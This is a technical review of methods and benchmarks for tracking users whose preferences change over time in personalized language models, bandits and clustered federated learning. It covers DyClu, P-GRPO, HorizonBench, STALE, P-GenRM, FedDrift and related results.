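Li, Wu and Wang prove an upper limit on DyClu's regret under three assumptions. Every change must noticeably alter the expected reward of at least some share of the options. Any two different preference vectors must be at least a distance $\gamma$ apart. And the options on offer must vary enough to give information about every feature. With high probability, regret after $T$ interactions is then at most of the order

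$$\sigma d\sqrt{T\log^2 T}\,\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}\;+\;C\sum_i\Gamma_i$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $p_k$ is the share of interactions in which preference vector $k$ applies, $\Gamma_i$ is the number of stable periods in user $i$'s history, and $C$ does not depend on $T$. The proof splits regret into three parts.

- Unavoidable learning: even a program that knew every group and every change would have to learn what each group wants. This is the term with $\sqrt{T}$, and it shows the benefit of groups. For 100 users in five equally common groups, the sum over $k$ is about 2.2, while it would be 10 if every user had a different vector.
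- Late detection: until DyClu notices a change, it uses an outdated record. This costs at most a fixed amount per change, which grows with the length of the window in which it counts rejections.
- Wrong grouping: DyClu may pool a user with people who want something else, or fail to pool her with people who want the same. The limit on this cost is proportional to $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$, so groups that are half as far apart can cost four times as much.

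The loss from learning shrinks toward zero per interaction as the system gains experience. But if users keep changing at a steady rate, the other two losses need not shrink. For example, with a window of 50 interactions and a change every 1,000, DyClu could work from an outdated record in about 5 percent of interactions under the guarantee, however long it runs. The final formula partly hides this because it treats the window length as a constant, even though detecting small changes requires a long window.

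### DyClu in simulations

The simulated users had preference vectors with 25 features, and each user's vector changed at random times. Li, Wu and Wang compared DyClu with four other methods. LinUCB neither groups users nor checks for changes, CLUB groups users but assumes their preferences are fixed, and adTS and dLinUCB check for changes but don't group users. The comparison also included a version of LinUCB that was given all the groups and changes in advance. The table shows total regret for 100 users in four of the paper's nine settings.

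| Setting | LinUCB | CLUB | adTS | dLinUCB | DyClu | Groups and changes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 preference vectors, stable for 400 to 2,500 interactions | 19,954 | 20,274 | 9,872 | 2,432 | 853 | 115 |
| The same with 100 preference vectors | 21,950 | 22,280 | 10,961 | 2,549 | 1,958 | 873 |
| 10 vectors, stable for 200 to 400 interactions | 39,249 | 39,436 | 36,301 | 10,831 | 3,025 | 112 |
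| 10 vectors, stable for 400 to 2,500, twice the noise | 23,918 | 24,050 | 11,255 | 9,848 | 1,956 | 307 |

CLUB did slightly worse than LinUCB in all nine settings. Grouping users gave no benefit once their preferences changed, even though CLUB forms its groups while interacting with users. Re-clustering on a user's whole history may therefore be of little use unless the system also sets aside feedback from before the change. Most of the improvement over LinUCB came from detecting changes, and grouping reduced regret further. That extra gain was much smaller with 100 preference vectors, when users had less in common. Of the two methods that only detect changes, adTS did worse in all nine settings. In a separate test in which nobody's preferences changed, it raised too many false alarms.

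These conditions made changes easier to detect. The noise was 0.09 in most settings and the preference vectors were at least 0.9 apart, so a change would typically shift the reward of a randomly chosen option by at least twice the noise. In the rating example, the shift was only 0.8 times the noise. Users also seem to have had 2,500 interactions each, because LinUCB's regret is too large to have come from 2,500 interactions in total.

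Li, Wu and Wang also tested DyClu on real listening records from Last.fm, a music service. They kept only people with at least 800 observations and created 20 artificial users, each by joining the records of three real people end to end. DyClu earned more reward than the other methods, especially early on. But each change in this test is a sudden switch from one person to another, which is probably much bigger than the usual change in one person's taste.

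### Grouping people from stored comparisons

DyClu learns while it interacts with users, but developers of language models often start from a fixed set of comparisons that they have already collected. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study how to group people from such data. Their method uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a preference vector for each person, and pools two people's data only if

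$$\|\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2\|<\hat\gamma-\alpha(\text{CI}_1+\text{CI}_2)$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is a similarity threshold that the developer chooses, $\text{CI}_1$ and $\text{CI}_2$ measure the uncertainty of each person's estimate, and $\alpha$, which is at least 1, controls how cautious the method is. To be grouped, two people must have similar estimates, and both estimates must be reliable. Someone with little data has a large uncertainty, so the right-hand side is negative and the method doesn't group her with anyone. DyClu instead pools users by default until it finds evidence that they differ.

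A high threshold brings in more data, which reduces noise, but it also brings in people with different preferences, which causes bias. If the comparisons cover every feature well enough, Liu and colleagues show that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}+\hat\gamma\sqrt{\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of pooled comparisons and $\eta$ is the share that comes from people with different preferences. With 100 times as many comparisons, the noise term falls to a tenth, but the bias term stays the same if $\eta$ does. Setting $\hat\gamma$ no higher than the true distance between groups removes the bias, but developers rarely know that distance, and a low threshold also excludes people who would have been useful.

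Liu and colleagues report that their method reduced the shortfall by 61 percent compared with K-means and by 80 percent compared with a version of DBSCAN, another standard clustering method. They tested it on synthetic data and a dataset of Reddit summaries.

This method does not account for time. If a user changed her mind halfway through the dataset, her old comparisons still count as her own, and the bias term does not account for them. A developer could treat her older and newer comparisons as coming from two different people and use the threshold to determine whether to pool them, which would be close to DyClu's approach.

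The paper's second method asks the user to compare pairs of answers chosen to reveal the most about the features her group's data covers worst. When the stored data are very uneven, one such comparison can be worth as much as $d$ ordinary ones, where $d$ is again the number of features. In the experiments, 500 chosen comparisons reduced the shortfall by 58 percent compared with adding comparisons at random. A developer who suspects that a user's preferences have changed could use such comparisons to check, although few users would answer 500 questions.

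### Where language models depart from the theory

DyClu looks for sudden changes, but many preferences probably change gradually. Suppose that after 100 ratings averaging 0.8, a user's true average falls steadily to 0.4 over the next 100. If the system adds all the new ratings to her record, they lower the record's mean to about 0.7, which makes the drift harder to detect. With noise of 0.5, the test has only about a 9 percent chance of rejecting her last rating, compared with 5 percent for a user who hasn't changed. Comparing her latest 20 ratings with all the earlier ones would probably reveal the change, but still late.

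Feedback is also scarce. The people in PRISM had six dialogues on average, while DyClu's real-data test excluded anyone with fewer than 800 observations. With 1,000 users, a 5 percent chance of error and only one feature, the uncertainty formula in Liu and colleagues' method would require more than 2,500 comparisons from each of two people before pooling their data, even with the most generous sensible threshold. Practical versions would have to use a less conservative formula than the one in the proof.

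Scarce feedback is less of a problem when a whole group changes. If 100 students each give one new rating averaging 0.4, and the group's 10,000 old ratings averaged 0.8, then $s$ is about 63, far above any threshold in the table. This assumes that the noise of 0.5 includes the differences between students. DyClu looks for changes in each user separately, so it doesn't benefit from combining their ratings. A developer could test for shared drift in group averages much sooner than for individual users changing groups.

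The theory also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Liu and colleagues suggest using the output of a pretrained language model's second-to-last layer as the features and treating the last layer's weights as the user's preferences. But that output usually has thousands of dimensions, and the test needs at least as many observations as dimensions, both before and after the change, to guarantee that it can detect a change in any direction. Li, Wu and Wang reduced the Last.fm features to 25 dimensions, which makes the test practical but can hide changes in whatever the reduction leaves out. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the user's reward has changed. The developer would still have to retrain the language model or give it new information about the user.

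Personalization undermines the assumption that the options vary. A model that has learned that a user likes short answers will mostly give her short answers. If she starts to prefer long ones, she has few chances to show it, because she rarely sees two answers that differ much in length. To notice the change, the developer would have to show her some answers that, according to her current label, she won't like.

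## Controlled tests of models given outdated or wrong information about a user

Developers rarely know which user labels are outdated, so it is hard to measure from ordinary use how much harm those labels do. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying wrong or outdated information on purpose. They have scrambled group labels during training and, during use, given models long histories in which a user's preferences change partway through.

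### Scrambled group labels in P-GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained P-GRPO on MovieLens with ten groups and assigned every label at random. Under these conditions, grouping did not increase reward. They also ran a graded version, in which a fixed share of the training examples received a random label.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Share of the gain over GRPO that remains | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
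|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.66% | 100% | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 75.16% | 87% | 11.7 points |
| 50% | 74.28% | 63% | 12.0 points |
| 75% | 73.93% | 54% | 18.7 points |
| 100% | 72.03% | 3% | 18.4 points |
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.90% | | 12.5 points |

P-GRPO still seems to help when many labels are wrong, since nearly two-thirds of the gain remains when half of them are random. About 45 percent of the labels are actually wrong in that run, because one random label in ten is correct by chance. But the differences between neighbouring rows are small. The paper gives a p-value of 0.009 for the full gain of 3.76 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the two ends of the table clearly differ. The steady decline is still some evidence of a real effect, since five scores would fall in this exact order by chance only once in 120 times.

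Wang and colleagues write that the gap between groups also returns to the GRPO level as the labels get worse, but in their figures it rises to 18.4 points, well above GRPO's 12.5. Wrong labels may therefore harm the worst-served users even when average accuracy is no lower than with GRPO, although the gap also varied a lot when the labels were correct.

Random errors are only a rough stand-in for drift, and probably a mild one. If the groups are equally large and a share $\eta$ of labels is random, the mean in group $p$'s reward record settles at

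$$(1-\eta)\,\mu_p+\eta\,\bar\mu$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean over all users. Every baseline moves toward the overall mean, so the worst outcome is roughly the same as training without groups.

Drift moves particular users in a particular direction, which can be worse. Suppose two equally large groups have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. Half of the first group then adopts the second group's preferences but keeps the old label. The first group's record settles at 0.6, which is 0.2 too high for the users who changed and 0.2 too low for those who didn't. A single record for everybody would settle at 0.5, only 0.1 too high for the users who changed.

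The experiment also replaced labels separately for each example, so a user could have a wrong label in one example and the right one in the next, whereas an outdated label is wrong in every example. The prompts still contained the correct user description and list of recent films, so the test measures only the effect of a wrong baseline in training.

Another of the paper's tests is closer to a case where groups converge. Wang and colleagues wrote ten sets of seven simulated personas, ranging from very distinct to heavily overlapping, and trained P-GRPO on each set. The average reward fell from 0.66 for the most distinct set to 0.61 for the most similar. They interpret this as P-GRPO safely reverting to ordinary GRPO, but they don't report GRPO's scores on the same personas, so the reward may have fallen because the overlapping sets were harder.

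### HorizonBench's simulated users

Real conversations rarely record when or why someone's preferences changed, so Li and colleagues generated both the users and their conversations for HorizonBench. They based the rate of preference change on their 13-week survey.

Each of the 360 simulated users has a graph of linked preferences. Diet, for example, affects restaurant choice, which affects plans for going out. Over six simulated months, each life event has a 15 percent chance of changing the user's preferences. When that happens, a language model writes an event that could plausibly change two to five linked preferences and chooses a clearly different value for each. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what she now prefers. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.

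One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she finds stories comforting. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, she asks for a confidence boost the night before a radio debate. The model being tested reads her history and chooses among five replies: a three-step plan, a story, reflective questions, quick tips, and open-ended sympathy. Any of them could suit the moment, but the plan is the correct answer because it fits her current preference. The story is the outdated answer because it fits the preference she had in September.

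HorizonBench contains 4,245 such questions. The preference has changed in 59 percent of them and stayed the same in the rest, which serve as a comparison. A history averages about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens (word pieces), roughly the length of a 400-page book. About three-quarters of the conversations involve emotional support, joint storytelling or romance, and what people want from a coding assistant may change in quite different ways.

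No real person holds these preferences, so the correct answer depends on a language model's prediction of how an event would change someone. A heritage award might make one person want affirmation and have no effect on another. Li and colleagues had three annotators check 60 questions. The annotators saw the earlier preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose which of five values now described the user. The old value was among the five, so they could answer that nothing had changed. The majority picked the assigned new value for 86.7 percent of the questions, and all three did for 70 percent.

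The replies themselves can also be unclear. When two models read single replies and named the preference in each, their answers matched the intended preference about 82 percent of the time. If these two kinds of error are independent, a careful reader of the full history might correctly answer very roughly 70 percent of the questions on changed preferences, which seems a fairer standard for judging models than 100 percent.

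### How 25 models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8 percent. The average was 26.3 percent, and ten of the 25 models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. These ten included seven of the eight OpenAI models, among them GPT-5 at 13.5 percent.

Scores can fall below chance because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept only those that all five answered incorrectly, which were 9.4 percent of 45,006 candidates. If the models had guessed blindly and independently, about 33 percent would have survived, so they must often have found the right answer just by choosing the reply that seemed most suitable. That strategy tends to fail on the remaining questions, so a model that makes little use of the history will do worse than random guessing. When the researchers also kept questions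 that only three or four of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

The absolute scores are thus a poor measure of drift. Comparing results on changed and unchanged preferences is more informative. All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but by only 2.7 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). Most of the difficulty of HorizonBench would therefore remain if its users' preferences never changed. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, correctly answered 51.3 percent of the questions on changed preferences and 54.8 percent of those on unchanged ones.

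Li and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers that were the outdated option. With four wrong options, this share would be 25 percent if errors were spread evenly. The average was 29.2 percent, and all 25 models exceeded 25 percent, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI's reasoning models did about as badly on this measure as its other models.

This result depends heavily on which model generated the simulated users. Three models did so, for 120 users each:

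| Model that generated the users | Questions | Wrong answers that were the outdated one | Loss of accuracy when the preference had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

On 77 percent of the questions, the 25 models on average chose the outdated answer about as often as any other wrong answer. The models' overall tendency to favor outdated preferences comes almost entirely from o3's users, although the small loss of accuracy is similar for all three groups of users.

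For users generated by o3, stating both old and new preferences explicitly in the conversations, rather than only hinting at them, raised average accuracy only slightly, from 26.4 to 27.9 percent. Repeating the new preference didn't reliably help. Most histories express the new preference more often than the old one, but for two of the three generators, models did worse on those histories than on ones where the old preference was more frequent.

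Long delays don't explain the errors. In a version with shorter histories, where each preference was tested within two weeks of its last mention, the loss of accuracy on changed preferences grew to 5.7 points, though only 233 of its questions involved a change.

### Telling the model that the preference changed

The newest of the 25 models include Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which other models had overtaken by late 2026. Li and colleagues also gave a smaller test, with 200 questions about changed preferences, to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but not to any Claude model.

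The models first received the full history, then only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In a third version, the user added one sentence to the conversation about the event, saying that her preference had changed and what it was now.

| What the model read | Median length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
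|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 5,300 | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 95 percent of the text did not help, so finding the right passages was not the models' main problem. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests the models often failed to infer the new preference from the event.

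The effect is less certain for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, the researchers replaced the added sentence with one in which the user mentions clearing out her email inbox. This made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly half the gain from stating the change. The confidence interval for this increase just reaches zero, so the increase may be due to chance.

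Failed inference also can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's errors, because it still chose the wrong reply half the time after the user had stated her new preference. The model may have given too much weight to whichever reply seemed to suit the moment, and the filter had selected questions where doing so leads to the wrong choice.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 percent, not far below the roughly 70 percent estimated for a careful reader. Claude Opus 4.5 scored well below that on changed preferences, at 51.3 percent, though the two models answered different sets of questions. So the best score among the 25 models probably understates what the best current models can do.

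When the two newer models were wrong, however, they often chose the outdated answer. With the full history, that answer made up 41 percent of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's. These figures are stronger evidence that outdated preferences mislead models than the 29.2 percent average for the other 25 models, because the researchers drew the questions behind them from all three generators.

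Given the relevant conversations, both models answered more questions correctly when the user had shown the new preference in a later conversation than when the event was the only clue. GPT-6 Astra answered 35.2 percent correctly with the later conversation and 20.2 percent with only the event. Gemini 4 Argon answered 65.9 and 51.4 percent correctly.

### Retrieval and stored memories

Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages (retrieval) or keep a user memory instead of reading the whole history with each request. Li and colleagues tested whether either approach helps when a user's preferences have changed.

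In the retrieval test, five models received only ten turns from the history, chosen by keyword matching, by similarity of meaning (with two different encoders) or by recency. All four methods lowered accuracy for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1 percent to between 40.3 and 42.8 percent. The outdated preference also made up a larger share of wrong answers, 37 to 47 percent instead of about 30 percent.

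Search of this kind retrieves text that resembles the question, and a conversation about a promotion doesn't resemble a question about how someone likes to be comforted. Keyword matching found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 percent of questions, less than the 22.1 percent expected from picking turns at random. The system also keeps retrieving the old preference because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a request.

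Ten turns is a small amount to retrieve, since the average conversation in HorizonBench has about 27. A system that retrieved whole conversations or searched several times might do better.

The researchers tested Mem0, a user-memory system that uses a language model to extract and store facts as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 percent with Mem0's memories and 19.3 percent with the full history. This comparison is weak evidence about Mem0, because GPT-4.1 scored at the guessing level either way. GPT-4.1 was also one of the five models used to filter the questions.

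In another test, the two newer models each read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Each then answered from its notes and the current conversation. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 21.5 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0 to 42.0 percent. Summarizing lost information that Gemini 4 Argon could otherwise use, even with the irrelevant conversations removed.

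### Other benchmarks of changing users

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests of changing environments. One of them, PersonaMem-Evo, follows users' preferences through several changes. A simulated user might enjoy strenuous hikes, avoid hiking after an injury, and take up gentle walks after recovering. The test has 505 four-option questions about ten users, whose histories average about 175,000 tokens. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the user's profile alone or without the history.

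They tested eight models with A-Mem, a memory system that stores linked notes. The average score was 47.3 percent, with Kimi K2.6 best at 51.5 percent and guessing worth 25 percent. They also analysed a run with an overall score of 40.5 percent by type of question, and checked whether the memory contained all the evidence needed for an answer:

| What the question requires | Accuracy | Memory contained all the evidence |
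|---|---|---|
| Following a preference through its changes | 46.6% | 92.2% |
| Applying one preference to a new situation | 46.2% | 74.4% |
| Combining several preferences | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Deciding between conflicting preferences | 29.5% | 66.7% |

Questions about change were no harder than the others, which fits the small difference between changed and unchanged preferences in HorizonBench. The memory held everything needed for these questions more often than for any other type, but the model still got more than half of them wrong, so storing the evidence of a change isn't enough. Choosing between conflicting preferences was much harder, and an assistant faces a similar choice when it can't tell whether a new preference has replaced an old one or applies only in some situations.

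Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether assistants notice that newer information has made older information invalid. Someone who said she cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, for example, or someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Neither says that the earlier statement no longer holds. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios and asks about each in three ways:

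- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading request takes the old information for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

The best model got 55.2 percent right overall. Chao and colleagues found that models often accepted the false assumption in the misleading requests, and that systems often retrieved the new information but didn't use it. HorizonBench's results with only the relevant conversations suggest the same.

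STALE covers changes in circumstances as well as preferences, and some of these changes are temporary. A broken leg rules out cycling for a few months, but the user may love it as much as before, so an assistant should change this week's plans without deleting the preference. Some of the inferences are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. This is meant to show that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday.

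Two other benchmarks from 2026 put more weight on remembering. In *PERMA* (2026), preferences emerge and become more detailed as the user works on tasks with the assistant, but the test doesn't focus on new preferences replacing old ones. Most memory systems did better than ordinary retrieval because they link related interactions into one picture of the user, though conflicting signals reduced their performance. An assistant can thus be good at accumulating preferences and still poor at replacing them. Memora, as Li and colleagues describe it, comes closer to testing replacement. Its histories cover weeks to months of frequent additions, revisions and deletions, and its scoring penalizes answers that rely on obsolete memories.

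Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and assume a change that didn't happen. All 400 scenarios in STALE contain a real change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an assistant for discarding old information too readily. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, but it doesn't specifically test events that seem likely to change a preference but don't. In its simulation, 85 percent of life events change nothing. An assistant trained to update after every promotion or breakup might score well on tests of missed changes while repeatedly discarding preferences that its users still hold.

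## Experiments on re-assigning users to groups at test time

When a user's preferences change, a developer can change her group label without changing the language model. This takes less compute than retraining and is easy to undo. It helps only if the system can identify which group she now belongs to and serve her better in that group.

### The procedure

Re-assignment has five steps, and each system in this section covers only some of them.

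1. Collect recent feedback, such as choices between answers, ratings or corrections. A short window reacts faster to change but contains more noise.
2. Represent the user as a vector, for example by having a language model describe her preferences and converting the description into numbers.
3. Measure the distance from this vector to the centre of each stored group.
4. Keep the label, change it, or mix groups. The simplest rule picks the nearest group. A more cautious rule moves the user only if another group is closer by some margin, and a mixture might give one group 70 percent of the weight and another 30 percent.
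5. Open a new group if even the nearest centre is too far away. The new group then needs its own weights, examples or reward record, because a label with nothing behind it changes no answers.

### Borrowing preferences from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers most of steps 2 to 4. P-GenRM is a reward model, so it scores another model's answers. For each request, it reads three of the user's past choices and describes what she seems to want in this situation. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and uses them to grade the candidate answers.

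To form groups, the researchers converted these descriptions into vectors and ran K-means to find 50 centres, which they call prototypes. They then adjusted each prototype so that it better predicted, together with the request and the user's past choices, which answer the user had preferred. Two penalties kept each prototype close to the middle of its group and to its previous position. Finally, they assigned each description to its nearest prototype.

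Because the descriptions depend on the request, a person can match one prototype when she asks for music and another when she asks about moral responsibility. This suits preferences that vary with context, but it also means a new match doesn't by itself indicate drift.

When the system is in use, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users in that group. It scores each answer $m$ times from the user's own preferences and once from the preferences of each of $n$ similar users:

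$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}s_x^{\text{own}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

The two averages count equally, no matter how many similar users there are. The table shows how often the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots.

| Scores used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
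|---|---|---|
| Own preferences, no extra scoring | 72.68% | 65.32% |
| 16 from own preferences | 73.87% | 66.66% |
| 32 from own preferences | 75.59% | 67.65% |
| 16 own, 8 from similar users | 75.92% | 68.06% |
| 16 own, 16 from similar users | 72.59% | 64.61% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.90% | 57.65% |

The best setting gained 3.24 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.74 on PRISM. The PRISM gain is more reliable because the standard errors there are 0.6 to 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 on Chatbot Arena. But 32 scorings from the user's own preferences achieved more than four-fifths of the gain on both datasets without using other users' preferences.

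On eight A100 GPUs, the whole Chatbot Arena test took 23 minutes 5 seconds with the best setting, up 62 percent from 14 minutes 16 seconds. Finding similar users takes little compute, so most of the increase comes from the extra scoring.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to outdated labels. Relying only on similar users lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and by 7.7 on PRISM, where it was not far above chance. Those similar users came from the group the system considered the best match. Even a correct new label may therefore be a poor substitute for a few of the user's own recent choices.

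However, P-GenRM might not use a user's recent choices, because it picks past choices at random. If a user has made ten choices, three of them since her preferences changed, a random draw of three has a 1 in 120 chance of picking exactly the three recent ones. In 29 percent of draws, all the choices picked would predate the change. Using the latest three instead would be an easy fix, but Chatbot Arena and PRISM don't follow people through a change in preferences, so the scores don't measure how much it would help.

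*ClusterRAG* (Nkhata, Oyshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the wrong neighbours hurt performance. The system averages the vectors of each user's documents and groups users with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and sets the number of groups automatically. It then supplies the language model with documents from the user's own history and from the most similar user in the same group. In one test, the researchers replaced that neighbour with a random user.

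| Documents given to the model | Average error in predicted product ratings | Word overlap of paraphrased tweets (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.271 | 0.514 |
| Her own and a similar user's | 0.270 | 0.521 |
| The same, with a random user as the neighbour | 0.320 | 0.458 |

On these two tasks, a good neighbour barely helped, while a random one did considerable harm. An outdated group would probably do less harm than a random one, since a user whose preferences have changed still has something in common with her old group. Each figure comes from a single run, but if the pattern holds, when a user's group is uncertain, a system should rely on her own data instead of guessing the group.

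### Redrawing the groups

ClusterRAG forms its groups once, offline. Nkhata and colleagues suggest that a later version could periodically re-cluster all users, add users to groups incrementally, or update each user's vector and reassign them to a group, but they did not test any of these. Like P-GRPO's running mean, an updated vector would change slowly unless older documents were given less weight.

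Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, redrew groups after collecting new data, though their system, UNO, groups requests rather than users. A language model first turns the feedback in each conversation into rules, such as avoiding technical language in news reports. UNO then clusters the conversations by request and rules, and trains an adapter for each cluster. Some adapters write answers directly, while others criticize a draft that the base model then revises.

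A new request goes to the cluster with the nearest centre. If that centre is farther away than a set limit, the unmodified base model answers. A similar limit would make sense when assigning users to groups, because a generic answer is usually safer than one tailored to someone else.

To test whether UNO could keep learning, Wang and colleagues split the training data into two batches. They trained on the first and let the improved system talk to simulated users about the requests in the second. They then clustered all the conversations, but adopted the new clusters only if the number of clusters had changed. Otherwise they kept the old cluster centres and either continued training or retrained. Performance improved on most tasks.

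The rule of updating the clusters only when their number changes avoids needless reshuffling, but it would miss some kinds of drift. If two groups merge while a new one appears, or if a group shifts as a whole, the number stays the same and the outdated centres remain. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it added new requests without deliberately changing what the simulated users wanted.

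On average, UNO took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer as the base model, mainly because some requests need a draft, a critique and a revision.

### Tests in which group membership changes

The closest direct tests of re-clustering come from federated learning, in which many devices or organizations, called clients, train a model together without sharing their raw data. In clustered federated learning, each group of clients trains its own model. These tests use small image and data classifiers, not language models, but the researchers know when each client changed and can measure whether re-clustering helped.

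Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, treat drift as a clustering that changes over time. Their method, FedDrift, works as follows:

1. Each client tests all existing models on its newest data and joins the group whose model makes the smallest error.
2. If even the best model's error has risen by more than a threshold $\delta$ since the previous step, the client starts a model of its own.
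3. The server compares every pair of models and merges those that do almost as well on each other's data as on their own.

If $L_{ij}$ is the error of model $i$ on the data of group $j$, the distance between the groups is

$$D(i,j)=\max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\;L_{ji}-L_{jj},\;0)$$

FedDrift merges groups while the smallest distance between them is below $\delta$, so the same threshold determines when a client has changed and when two groups are alike. A simpler version, FedDrift-Eager, creates one new group for all clients that need a new model at the same time.

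In the synthetic tests, ten clients moved between two or four patterns at different times. The satellite-image test used real changes in land use across five world regions.

| Method | Circle data, 2 patterns | Digits, 2 patterns | Digits, 4 patterns | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on all data so far | 88.4% | 87.4% | 83.0% | 58.6% |
| One model, trained on the newest data only | 93.7% | 92.3% | 81.4% | 58.9% |
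| FedDrift-Eager | 97.8% | 95.5% | 90.7% | 61.8% |
| FedDrift | 97.8% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 64.8% |
| Correct groups known in advance | 97.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | not tested |

Every method in the table keeps training as data arrive, so the results show what re-clustering adds to continual updating, not which works better alone. With four patterns, re-clustering added more than ten points because no single model could suit clients that had conflicting needs at the same time. Forgetting old data didn't solve this. On another dataset, SEA, re-clustering made no clear difference with two patterns.

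The synthetic scores somewhat overstate performance because they leave out the steps at which clients changed and still had an outdated model. In one run with four patterns, six clients changed at once. Five started new models, FedDrift missed the sixth client's change, and merging the duplicate models took two more steps.

On the satellite images, FedDrift moved Africa to Oceania's model in 2014 and 2015, then gave Africa its own model in 2016. A personalized language model could similarly assign a user whose preferences have changed to the nearest group until there is enough data for a new one.

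FedDrift requires a lot of communication and computation because every client has to receive and test every model. Allowing only one new shared model per step reduces both, but it lowered accuracy on the four-pattern digits by 0.92 points.

*FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2024) studied when to move single clients and when to redraw all the groups, using satellite images from 302 clients. After many clients had changed at once, moving them one at a time left the groups more mixed than with no grouping at all, because each client moved toward a group centre that the other moves had already made obsolete. But redrawing every group after every change was unstable, because K-means starts from random centres and can produce quite different groups even when little has changed. Always redrawing sometimes gave accuracy up to 5 percent lower than selective redrawing.

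FIELDING first moves each client that has changed to the nearest group, keeping the group centres fixed, and then recalculates them. If any centre has moved by more than a third of the average distance between centres, it redraws all the groups. On three datasets with real changes, FIELDING improved final accuracy by 1.9 to 5.9 percent over a single model, while a method that only moved individual clients brought no improvement.

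Re-clustering only the clients that took part in the latest training round lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 percent in most rounds. Personalized language models face a similar problem with users who rarely give feedback. These users' preferences may change as often as anyone's, but they stay in their old groups if the system re-clusters only active users.

Other researchers have since found weaknesses in how these methods recognize change. *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) reports that FedDrift settles slowly because it has to retrain new models, and that it fails to merge groups that follow the same pattern if their members' data contains different mixtures of categories. *FedDAA* (2025) adds that drift methods often mistake other changes in the data for a change in the pattern itself, and discard old data that is still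 useful. For a chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a new topic as a new preference.

None of the language-model experiments in this section compares re-clustering with continual updating for a model trained on groups of users whose preferences then drift. FedDrift's results make it plausible that combining the two would work best, at least when users change at different times and in different directions. But its clients received a new batch of labelled data at every step, which is far more than most chatbot users provide.

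### Asking questions instead of assigning a group

A system can also work out what a user wants without stored groups. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which generates 20 answers to a question (or 40 images) and asks the user to compare a few pairs.

Each answer has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and the user has an unknown preference vector $\theta$. If she prefers $y$ to $y'$, UserAlign rules out every $\theta$ that does not satisfy

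$$\theta\cdot(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))\ge 0$$

It then compares the current favourite with the answer that could beat it by the most under any remaining $\theta$. It can stop once no answer could be much better than the favourite.

The researchers tested it with 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the selected answer to the model's default. One comparison method chose the pairs at random.

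| Method | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
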